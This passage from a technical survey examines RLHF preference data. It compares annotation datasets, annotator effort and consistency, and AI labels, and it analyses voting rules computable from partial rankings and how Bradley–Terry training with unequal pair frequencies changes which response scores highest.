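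Annotators wrote their own messages, and their choices determined how the conversation continued, so two people would rarely judge the same pair of responses. The data therefore can't show which response in a given pair a majority would prefer. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

The interface let annotators indicate how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Discarding weak preferences removes many near-guesses, but it can change the winner. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer a to b, and 40% strongly prefer b. A majority prefers a, but all the remaining comparisons favor b.

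Newer datasets involve more people, and some record who gave each answer. The table compares four public datasets. PRISM, from 2024, collected scores for model responses from a varied group of people, focusing on values and controversial topics. The figures for HelpSteer3 come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and those for the other three come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Two averages in the table were calculated by dividing one total by another.

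| Dataset | Task | Size | Annotators | Judgments per annotator | Annotators per prompt | Answers linked by annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless (2022) | Choose one of two | 169,352 choices | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) | 1 | No |
| PRISM (2024) | Score several responses | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | Yes |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Compare two on a six-step scale | 40,476 pairs | over 6,400 | about 19 kept (mean) | 3 to 5, with 3 kept | No identifier listed |
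| Community Alignment (2025) | Pick the best of four | 233,319 choices | 3,603 | 67 (median) | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Yes |

The last column matters because a person's answers to different questions reveal more when they can be read together.

#### HelpSteer3

Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset compared two responses on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". The scale had no midpoint, but annotators could mark both responses as invalid. They wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice. Annotators who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers.

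Wang and colleagues then dropped any pair for which at least one annotator had marked neither response as valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three answers that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The overall verdict is the rounded average of the three.

Suppose five annotators give a pair the scores −3, −1, +1, +1 and +2, where negative scores favor response 1. The filter keeps +1, +1 and +2. The dataset then contains only the three annotators who preferred response 2, although two of the five preferred response 1, one of them strongly.

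The dataset's agreement score is 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues credit this unusually high score to the filtering and careful recruitment. The score describes the published labels fairly, but it is a poor guide to how often people agree about responses. NVIDIA publishes the individual answers it kept, with their explanations, so users can see the remaining disagreement.

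On the strength scale, annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, while those from another vendor gave answers closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the second group had easier prompts. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

#### Community Alignment

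Researchers at Meta built the Community Alignment dataset with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn of a conversation, annotators picked the best of four responses. Each choice shows that the annotator preferred one response to the other three, but not how they would rank those three. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same four responses. This is about as close as a large RLHF dataset comes to an election, although each person gave only a first choice.

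Zhang and colleagues were also concerned about which responses annotators see. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, who each picked from four responses to 20 everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely between secular and traditional answers, and between answers that stressed personal autonomy and ones that stressed economic and physical security. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and autonomy.

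Developers usually produce the options by sampling a model several times independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that stressed security 30% of the time. When they instead asked a model to write all four responses in one go, reflecting diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four opening responses and adds an ordinary response as the fourth.

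They then tested whether the options affect what a model can learn, using an AI judge in place of people. The judge always favored a particular value, such as tradition. Models trained on independently sampled options hardly changed. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse options expressed the chosen value better than their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge's preference was clear and constant throughout, so the first set of models failed to learn it because the options were too alike. Asking annotators to rank all four options instead of picking one would probably not have helped much, since the options differed little on the chosen value.

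### Time and effort

Few studies have compared how long people take to rank model responses with how long they take to choose between two, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks. That evidence suggests that reading takes up much of the time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each made 100 judgments on each of two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and the median judgment took 47 or 48 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately difficult prompts and long responses, choosing between two responses took 419 seconds. Having annotators also mark the passages they liked and disliked raised this only to 455 seconds.

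If annotators spend most of their time reading, further questions about the same responses add little time, which favors rankings. If reading a response takes 60 seconds and each comparison takes another 10, a choice between two responses takes 130 seconds. Ranking four responses takes at most five comparisons, or 290 seconds. After allowing for the overlap between pairs, the ranking provides as much information as about 4.6 yes-or-no answers. That is 63 seconds per answer, about half the time a single choice takes. But two people could each judge a pair in the same 290 seconds of annotator time, which developers may prefer if they want to know how views differ across a population.

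The calculation also assumes that people read the last response as carefully as the first. Experiments on elections give some reason to doubt this. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) describes work by Cunow and colleagues, who found that voters put less effort into learning candidates' positions and relied more on arbitrary shortcuts when the number of candidates increased from three to six. Annotators differ from these voters, since they are paid and have all the text in front of them. Still, six is within the range of list lengths that InstructGPT's annotators ranked, and nine long responses are a lot to hold in mind.

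Comparisons aren't always quicker than ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing image captions than at rating them one at a time. Each comparison required about twice as much reading, which may have offset the time saved by an easier decision. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared repeated rounds of picking the best and worst items with rating each item once on a slider. The results were similar, but the slider was cheaper because annotators did not have to revisit items each round.

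Explaining a judgment can take far longer than making it. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took about five minutes per item to go back over their judgments and talk through their reasoning. The written explanations in HelpSteer3 are only a sentence or two long, so they probably take less time.

### Agreement between people

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time, while InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This difference is not evidence that rankings are more reliable than single choices, because the two projects had different prompts, instructions and hiring methods, and the first figure compares researchers with annotators while the second compares annotators with each other. OpenAI's screening test may not explain its higher figure either, since a separate group who had not taken the test agreed with one another 77% of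 the time.

In a fairer test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had people judge the visual quality of the same images through pairwise comparisons and through separate ratings on a five-point scale. It ranked the images by each annotator's answers and measured how well this ranking correlated with the group's, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators also used the rating scale very differently. One gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of images, and another gave one of those scores to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem, but their advantage in agreement was modest, and images are much quicker to take in than long answers.

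Other evidence favors detailed ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model responses on five qualities, using a five-point scale. They trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using the full scale, a three-point version, and a two-point version that left out neutral ratings. Average toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the full scale reduced toxicity scores about 22% more than the two-point version.

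This experiment measures what is lost when developers simplify existing ratings. It does not show how people would have answered a two-point question, or whether they would have found it easier. The two-point version also left out the neutral ratings, so it had less data to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

Ali and colleagues also tried several ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, replacing each response's ratings with the majority view reduced it by 0.158, and using only responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. These methods, too, leave different amounts of data, but the last result should worry developers who treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. About 85% of the responses had received differing ratings, so requiring agreement discards most of the dataset.

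### Consistency over time

Two people can disagree without either making a mistake, but it is harder to explain why one person would answer the same question differently on two occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators have no settled preference to report. They draw on a long tradition of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next, apparently because many of them had no opinion but answered anyway.

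Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, where some people had scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a simple greeting and its reply three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any real preference and another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model.

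These cases were selected because their scores differed, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges (20%), the same person gave the two exchanges scores that differed by 15 points or more. That figure may be too low, because the study also reports an average difference of 24 points across all the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of them differing by less than 15.

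Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. It included three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People rated the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different technical terms.

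The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. Another possible explanation is that a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may favor strict annotators as well as careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

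These results also may not apply to comparisons. If a person scores everything 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday, every rating changes but the ranking stays the same. Inconsistent ratings therefore don't necessarily mean inconsistent rankings, although a uniform shift is unlikely to explain the greeting that received 10, 50 and 100.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect.

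If each annotator had a stable preference and each answer had an independent 80% chance of matching it, an annotator who compared the same pair twice would make the same choice 68% of the time. At 80% accuracy, the chance of getting every comparison right is about 33% when sorting four responses with five comparisons, and less than 1% when sorting ten responses with 22. A complete ranking can therefore look much more certain than the judgments behind it. Real annotators would do better on pairs with an obvious winner and worse on close ones, and a ranking with one mistake may still be useful.

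Developers could measure how consistently annotators answer by repeating a small share of their questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Most RLHF datasets include no repeated questions, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement in them comes from individual annotators being inconsistent.

### Labels from AI models

AI models can now do much of this work without fatigue. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023, replaced human annotators with OpenAI's GPT-4. An AI judge can compare all 45 pairs among ten responses at little cost, or rank the whole list. *iREPO* (2024) had nine language models rank lists of responses and combined their rankings into scores.

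An AI judge's choice can depend on which response comes first, so developers usually ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025). Comparing every pair among ten responses this way takes 90 questions, which is still cheap. Wang and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

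Better models may overcome these weaknesses, but accuracy is a harder problem when there is no correct answer. The nine models in iREPO picked the preferred response about 80% of the time on a version of UltraFeedback. But the preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so this figure measures their agreement with another AI model rather than with people.

For the same reason, AI labels satisfy the complete-ranking assumption only in form. A model can rank every response on a list, but it isn't one of the people whose preferences are meant to be aggregated. The ballots of nine models may also be much more alike than the ballots of nine people. Zhang and colleagues found that the values in the English responses of their 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. They measured what the models wrote, not how they would judge others' writing, but the result gives little reason to expect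 a group of models to vote like a population.

AI judges are more useful when people have already decided what to look for. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to choose which of two responses better reflected a stated value, such as tradition. The judge was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value, on model-generated responses that the researchers had selected and labeled by the values they expressed. A model can make this choice from the text, without information about how many people share the value.

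Developers can also use models to try to predict what a particular person would choose. *PERSONAJUDGE* attempts this using each evaluator's past judgments and spoken explanations. Accurate predictions could fill in comparisons that the person never made, but developers would still need real answers from that person to make and check the predictions.

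## Which voting rules can be computed from partial rankings

Suppose annotators never made mistakes and a developer could hire any number of them, but each could rank only a few responses from a longer list. The developer would eventually know exactly how the population ranks every small subset, but would never see a complete ranking. This is enough to find the winner under some voting rules, but not under others, including plurality.

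In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern and colleagues worked out which voting rules can be computed from partial rankings. They had in mind online platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan's government used to gauge opinion on ride-sharing apps. Users submit opinions and vote on other people's, but nobody has time to read them all.

The model has m candidates, and an algorithm can ask about any subset of up to t of them, where t is smaller than m. Each query returns the exact share of the population that ranks the subset in each possible order. Real data give only estimates of these shares, so a rule that cannot be computed in this model also cannot be computed in practice.

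Two profiles are t-indistinguishable if every query of size t has the same answer in both. If they also have no winner in common, an algorithm limited to such queries can't find the right winner in both.

### Identical pairs, different favorites

Three responses are enough to show the problem.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the voters | a ≻ b ≻ c | b ≻ a ≻ c |
| The other half | c ≻ b ≻ a | c ≻ a ≻ b |
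| Prefer a to b | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer b to c | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer a to c | 50% | 50% |
| Rank a first | 50% | 0% |

Each population consists of two equal groups with opposite rankings, so its voters split evenly on every pair. But half of Population 1 ranks *a* first, and nobody in Population 2 does.

Suppose a, b and c are again a direct answer, an answer with warnings and a refusal. Everyone's second choice is the answer with warnings in Population 1 and the direct answer in Population 2. A developer looking for a compromise would want b for Population 1 and a for Population 2, but can't tell from the pairwise comparisons which population they came from. A reward model that fits the comparisons exactly gives all three responses the same score, so training would not change how often the language model gives each response relative to the others.

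This example doesn't quite prove that plurality is out of reach. Half of each population ranks c first, so c ties for the win in both, and an algorithm that always returned c would be right both times. Halpern and colleagues close this gap by mixing copies of the two populations with the responses relabeled. With three responses, the result is three populations:

| Ranking | a leads | b leads | c leads |
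|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Three populations rank responses a, b and c, and a different response leads in each. Half the voters rank the leader first and half rank it last, while the other two responses each get 25% of first places. Every pair still splits evenly, so an algorithm that sees only pairwise comparisons receives the same data from all three populations and must return a, b and c with the same probabilities each time. At least one of those probabilities is no more than 1/3, so in the population where that response leads, the algorithm picks the leader no more often than random guessing would.

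### Larger subsets

Showing people more responses at a time doesn't solve the problem unless they see the whole list. The general construction uses two populations. In the first, every ranking keeps a and b next to each other. A separate coin flip puts each remaining response above or below them, and the responses on each side are in random order. If the number of responses above the pair is even, a comes before b, and if it is odd, b comes before a. The second population is the same except that a and b trade places.

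The table shows both populations for four responses. Braces mean that the two orders of c and d are equally common.

| Above a and b | Share of voters | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither c nor d | 25% | a ≻ b ≻ {c, d} | b ≻ a ≻ {c, d} |
| Only c | 25% | c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d | c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d |
| Only d | 25% | d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c | d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c |
| Both c and d | 25% | {c, d} ≻ a ≻ b | {c, d} ≻ b ≻ a |

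If people rank only a, b and c, their answers don't show whether d is above or below the others. The number of responses above a and b is therefore as likely to be even as odd, so each order of a and b is equally common in both populations. The two populations also look the same if people rank only a, c and d, because swapping a and b doesn't change whether a is above c or d. The populations give identical answers for every subset of three, even though 25% of the first population ranks a first and nobody in the second does.

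The same argument works for a list of any length m. Halpern and colleagues conclude that even with exact data on every subset of m−1 responses, an algorithm can't guarantee a better than 1/m chance of finding a plurality winner.

However, this result covers the worst case, and the mistakes may be small. With ten responses and subsets of nine, the winner in the construction has 10.04% of first places and the others have just under 10% each, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. With pairs alone, a much bigger lead can go undetected. Suppose half the voters rank one response first, the other half rank it last, and everyone ranks the other nine in random order. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all ten were equally popular, but this response has 50% of first places and each of the others has about 5.6%.

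*A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz, 2016) provides a way to measure how much information about a profile is missing from partial rankings. A profile over four responses consists of 24 numbers, the shares of voters with each possible ranking. Rankings of pairs provide some independent facts about these numbers, rankings of triples add more, and the rest can be learned only from complete rankings. The counts below include one for the fact that the shares add up to 100%.

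| Responses | Numbers in the profile | Facts known from all pairs | Facts known from all subsets with one response missing | Facts only complete rankings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 76 | 44 |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 455 | 265 |

For longer lists, the last column stays at about 37% of the total, while the share known from pairs falls toward zero. This matters only because people disagree, since pairs would completely reveal a ranking that everyone shared.

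The obstacle to computing a voting rule from partial rankings is that each ballot omits some responses, not that voters provide too little information. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) notes that one question per voter is enough to find the plurality winner if every voter names a favorite from the whole list. Ranking nine of ten responses conveys far more information than naming a favorite among all ten, but it may not reveal the voter's favorite, which could be the omitted response. The plurality winner can be computed for the shared prompts in the Community Alignment dataset because each annotator picked a favorite from the same four responses.

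### The scoring rules that remain

Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules, which give a response a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Suppose a voter ranks a response jth out of m. The number of subsets of size t in which it comes kth is

$$\binom{j-1}{k-1}\binom{m-j}{t-k},$$

because such a subset must include k−1 of the j−1 responses above it and t−k of the m−j responses below it. Queries of size t reveal how often each response comes kth, so an algorithm can use this formula as a scoring rule, with one rule for each k from 1 to t. It can also use any weighted sum of those rules. Halpern and colleagues proved that these are the only scoring rules it can use. For any other, it can't guarantee better than a 1/m chance of finding a winner.

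The formula is a polynomial in j of degree t−1, and its weighted sums give every polynomial of that degree or lower, so these are the rules whose points follow such a polynomial. With pairs, the points must fall on a straight line, which leaves only Borda, its reverse and the useless rule that gives every position the same points. With subsets of three, the points can also follow a parabola. Plurality gives zero points to m−1 positions, and a polynomial with that many zeros has degree at least m−1 unless it is zero everywhere. Plurality therefore needs complete rankings or a direct question about favorites. Counting last places and counting how often a response is among the top two or three of a longer list have the same problem.

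Larger subsets allow rules that give more weight to the top of the ballot. The table shows the points that result from counting how often a response comes first in subsets of ten.

| Subset size | Points for positions 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 36, 28, 21, 15, 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 84, 56, 35, 20, 10, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 9 | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Developers who ask for the best response in random subsets of four, drawn from ten responses, are in effect using the third of these rules, which is between Borda and plurality. The rule for subsets of nine is very close to plurality. A response wins under both the subsets-of-nine rule and plurality if its share of first places is more than about 11 percentage points above every other response's.

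Halpern and colleagues have an equally negative result for single transferable vote, called instant runoff when there is one winner. This rule repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. No algorithm limited to subsets of m−1 responses can guarantee better than a 1/m chance of finding the winner.

The proof arranges the responses in a circle, and nearly every voter's last choice is the response right after their favorite. When a response is eliminated, its votes go to all the remaining responses except the next one in the circle, which then has the fewest votes and is eliminated too. The first elimination therefore determines the winner. A group as small as 1/m² of the population decides that elimination through its first choices, which can't be determined from rankings of smaller subsets of the responses.

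### Rules that need only pairs

Two populations are 2-indistinguishable exactly when they have the same pairwise majority table. Pairs are therefore sufficient for any rule that uses only the table. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) follows a classification by Peter Fishburn that separates rules that use only the direction of each majority from rules that also use its size. Copeland uses only the direction, while Borda also uses the size. So do two other well-known rules:

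- Minimax picks the response whose worst head-to-head result is best.
- Kemeny picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual preferences, counted over all voters and pairs.

*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) also lists maximal lotteries, which choose a winner at random with carefully set probabilities.

In the opening example about a risky question, a's worst head-to-head result is 60%, b's is 40% and c's is 5%, so minimax picks a. Kemeny picks a ≻ b ≻ c, because a ranking that reversed any majority would agree with fewer voters. Copeland also puts a first, but Borda picks b from the same table. So having enough data to compute a rule doesn't show that it is the right rule.

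The table is also enough to check Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, the two axioms at the center of Ge and colleagues' work. With exact data on complete preferences, a unanimous preference appears as 100%, and the majorities can be read directly. Unanimity is still difficult to find in a sample.

Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, explain what a rule gives up when it uses only pairwise margins. They use an election with a Democrat (D), a moderate Republican (M) and a more extreme Republican (R):

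| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37% | D ≻ M ≻ R |
| 3% | D ≻ R ≻ M |
| 32% | R ≻ M ≻ D |
| 28% | M ≻ R ≻ D |

Instant runoff eliminates M, who has the fewest first places, and R then beats D. Now suppose 3% of voters switch to preferring M to R. If they are the second group of Democrats, M still has only 28% of first places and R still wins. If they are Republicans who ranked R first, M rises to 31% and R falls to 29%, so R is eliminated and M wins. The winners differ even though both changes produce the same pairwise table, with M's share against R up from 65% to 68% and the other pairs unchanged.

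A rule based on margins must treat the two changes alike. Ding and colleagues call this requirement preferential equality and defend it as equal respect for voters. They accept that it is less compelling if people are sure of their first choice but pick between second and third almost at random. Tired annotators could easily choose this way at the end of a list.

Under their other requirement, neutral reversal, adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings must not change the result. For complete rankings, they proved that a rule depends only on margins if and only if it meets both requirements. Neutral reversal is the more doubtful of the two for RLHF. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue two opposite rankings favor the candidates in the middle over the polarizing ones at the ends. Populations 1 and 2 both consist entirely of pairs of opposite rankings. Any rule that uses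 only pairwise comparisons must treat both populations as complete ties, even though each has a response that nobody ranks last.

### The number of queries

Even when pairwise comparisons are enough to determine the winner, an algorithm may need many of them. If annotators split evenly on 44 of the 45 pairs among ten responses, the last pair decides the Borda winner, so an algorithm that skips it may choose the wrong response. Halpern and colleagues proved that a deterministic algorithm must cover every pair to guarantee finding a Borda winner. For 100 responses, this takes at least 4,950 queries if each query compares two responses. A query about four responses covers six pairs, which lowers the bound to at least 825 queries.

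Randomness doesn't help much in the smallest case. With three responses, an algorithm that queries one pair can't guarantee more than a 1/3 chance of finding the Borda winner, and one that queries two pairs can't guarantee more than 1/2.

Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer queries. An algorithm can run a knockout tournament, which any Condorcet winner must win, and then compare the champion with the responses it hasn't faced. This takes at most 15 queries for ten responses and 192 for 100. Each query still requires enough annotators to estimate how the population splits between the two responses.

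*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) studies a setting closer to RLHF, where each voter ranks one random subset of the candidates. If each voter compares one random pair out of 21 candidates, about 10% of voters see any given candidate, but only one in 210 sees any given pair. Borda averages a candidate's results over all opponents, so it can work with few voters per pair. Minimax depends on a candidate's single worst result, so the vote share for each pair must be accurate. If voters rank seven candidates instead of two, one in ten voters compares any given pair.

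Estimating scores very precisely requires many voters, even under Borda. For 21 candidates compared in pairs, Bentert and Skowron say that about 72,000 voters are enough to estimate the winner's score to within 1% with more than 99.9% probability. Their own formula gives a higher number, and a direct calculation gives roughly a million. Developers seldom need such precision. In Bentert and Skowron's simulations, a few hundred voters were usually enough to choose a candidate whose score was reasonably close to the best.

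### From elections to reward models

The impossibility results allow for any preference profile, while reward models assume that preferences have some structure. Under the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings, scores learned from pairs also determine how many people rank each response first. If every pair among three responses splits evenly, the model predicts that each response is the favorite of a third of voters. That prediction is wrong for all three populations in which one response leads with 50% of first choices. The model can infer first choices from pairwise data because it treats disagreement as random error. Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to assume that preferences are linear in known features, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies how many comparisons per voter this approach requires.

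Many real profiles are also easier than the worst case. The share of voters who rank a response first can't exceed the share who prefer it to any particular alternative. In the opening example, this limits first-place shares to 60% for a, 40% for b and 5% for c. The three shares add up to 100%, so a has at least 55% and must be the plurality winner. When every pair splits evenly, the same reasoning shows only that each response has between 0% and 50%.

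*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses limits of this kind to train models whose outputs reflect the range of views in a population. Ideally, a response that is the favorite of 30% of people would appear 30% of the time. The paper concludes that no method can guarantee this from pairwise data, because those data don't determine how many people have each response as their favorite. It instead works out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and aims for a model whose output frequencies are close to them.

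The theorems also concern choosing one winner from a fixed list, not scoring new responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the language model, and therefore its responses, may change while developers are still collecting data. Being unable to compute plurality matters little under these conditions, because people asked for their favorite among all possible responses would rarely name the same one, and near-copies would split the vote. Dai and Fleisig accordingly see no clear equivalent in RLHF of the rule that a response ranked first by a majority should win. The results for plurality and single transferable vote matter more when developers have a short, fixed list, such as a few ways of handling a controversial question.

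The conclusion about indistinguishable populations still holds despite these differences, because it depends on the data, not the training method. If two populations produce the same pairwise comparisons, using a larger reward model, a different loss function or more annotators won't distinguish them. Scoring new responses doesn't help either, because the reward model learns to score them from the same comparisons.

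Pairwise comparisons are enough for standard RLHF, which follows the Borda order when every pair is compared equally often. They are also enough if developers switch to Copeland or minimax. But the totals for each pair don't show how many people consider a response the worst option, or whether an even split hides a compromise that everyone could accept. To find out, developers could show each annotator all the responses they want to compare, or give the same person several pairs and record who answered. Someone who has compared a with b, b with c and a with c has in effect ranked all three.

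## What happens when comparisons are pooled and some pairs are shown more often

Standard RLHF puts everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fits a single Bradley–Terry model to it. The log-likelihood has one term per comparison, so a pair that appears twice as often has twice the weight. Complete rankings avoid this issue because each ballot compares every pair of candidates exactly once. In RLHF, the choice of which pairs to show, and how often, can change which response scores highest even if the annotators and their preferences stay the same.

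Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show exactly how the choice enters. They prove that Bradley–Terry training minimizes

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} w_{ab}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)\big),$$

where $w_{ab}$ is how often annotators compare a with b, $p_{ab}$ is the share of answers that favor a, and the KL term measures how far the model's predicted share is from the real one. If some set of scores reproduces every share, all the terms can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the model has to be wrong about some pairs, and the weights determine which errors cost the most. There is little reason to expect an exact fit when annotators want different things.

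### The Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the question the annotator was answering. In Anthropic's early data, some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%.

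Their theorem describes how pooled training settles such conflicts. The fitted scores put responses in the order of their Borda counts, provided that:

- every pair is equally likely to appear,
- the number of comparisons is unlimited, and
- the model can give each response any score.

The proof uses the first-order conditions, which are the equations that hold where the likelihood stops rising. For each response a,

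$$\sum_{c\neq a} w_{ac}\,\big[\sigma(r_a-r_c)-p_{ac}\big]=0.$$

When all the weights are equal, this means that a's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. If one response has a higher score than another, its predicted total is also higher, because its predicted chance of winning is higher against every common opponent and above one half against the other response. Its actual total, which is its Borda count, must therefore be higher too. The argument fails when the weights differ from pair to pair, since the two responses may then face a different mix of opponents.

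The theorem also means that annotators can gain by misreporting, a well-known weakness of Borda count. In the electorate where 60% rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 35% rank b ≻ c ≻ a and 5% rank c ≻ b ≻ a, b beats a by 1.35 points to 1.20. But a would win if slightly more than 15% of voters, all supporters of a, falsely claimed to prefer c to b.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The table compares the same electorate's true shares with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The last three columns differ only in how often annotators see the pair a–b relative to each of the other two pairs.

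| | True share | Equally often | 1.75 times as often | 4 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to b | 60% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Prefer a to c | 60% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 79.3% |
| Prefer b to c | 95% | 79.4% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| Highest score | – | b | a and b tie | a |

When each pair is shown equally often, the scores are about 1.35 for b, 1.13 for a and 0 for c. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer b to a, although 60% rank a first. The effect of this 0.22-point gap on training depends on the KL penalty. If the original model gives a and b equally often and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, the trained model gives b about nine times as often as a.

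To find the point where the order changes, suppose a–b appears w times as often as each other pair. The first-order conditions for a and b are

$$w\big[\sigma(r_a-r_b)-0.6\big]+\big[\sigma(r_a-r_c)-0.6\big]=0,$$
$$w\big[\sigma(r_b-r_a)-0.4\big]+\big[\sigma(r_b-r_c)-0.95\big]=0.$$

If a and b have equal scores, the model predicts an even split between them and the same share s for each against c. The first equation then gives s = 0.6 + 0.1w, and the second gives s = 0.95 − 0.1w. Both hold only when w = 1.75.

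When w is above 1.75, a must have a higher score than b. If b's score were at least as high as a's, the first equation would put a's predicted share against c at 0.6 + 0.1w or more, and the second would put b's at 0.95 − 0.1w or less. For w above 1.75, a's predicted share against c would then be larger than b's, which is impossible if b's score is at least as high. In a dataset of 3,750 comparisons, the tie occurs when 1,750 are between a and b and each of the other two pairs has 1,000. Any further shift toward comparisons between a and b puts a ahead, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

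The other pairs matter too. The same steps show that a leads exactly when

$$w_{ab}\left(\frac{1}{w_{ac}}+\frac{1}{w_{bc}}\right)>3.5.$$

So a also ranks first if a–c appears less than 0.4 times as often as the other two pairs. Additional comparisons with c lower a's score, even though a wins 60% of them, because the fitted model predicts that a will win about 76%.

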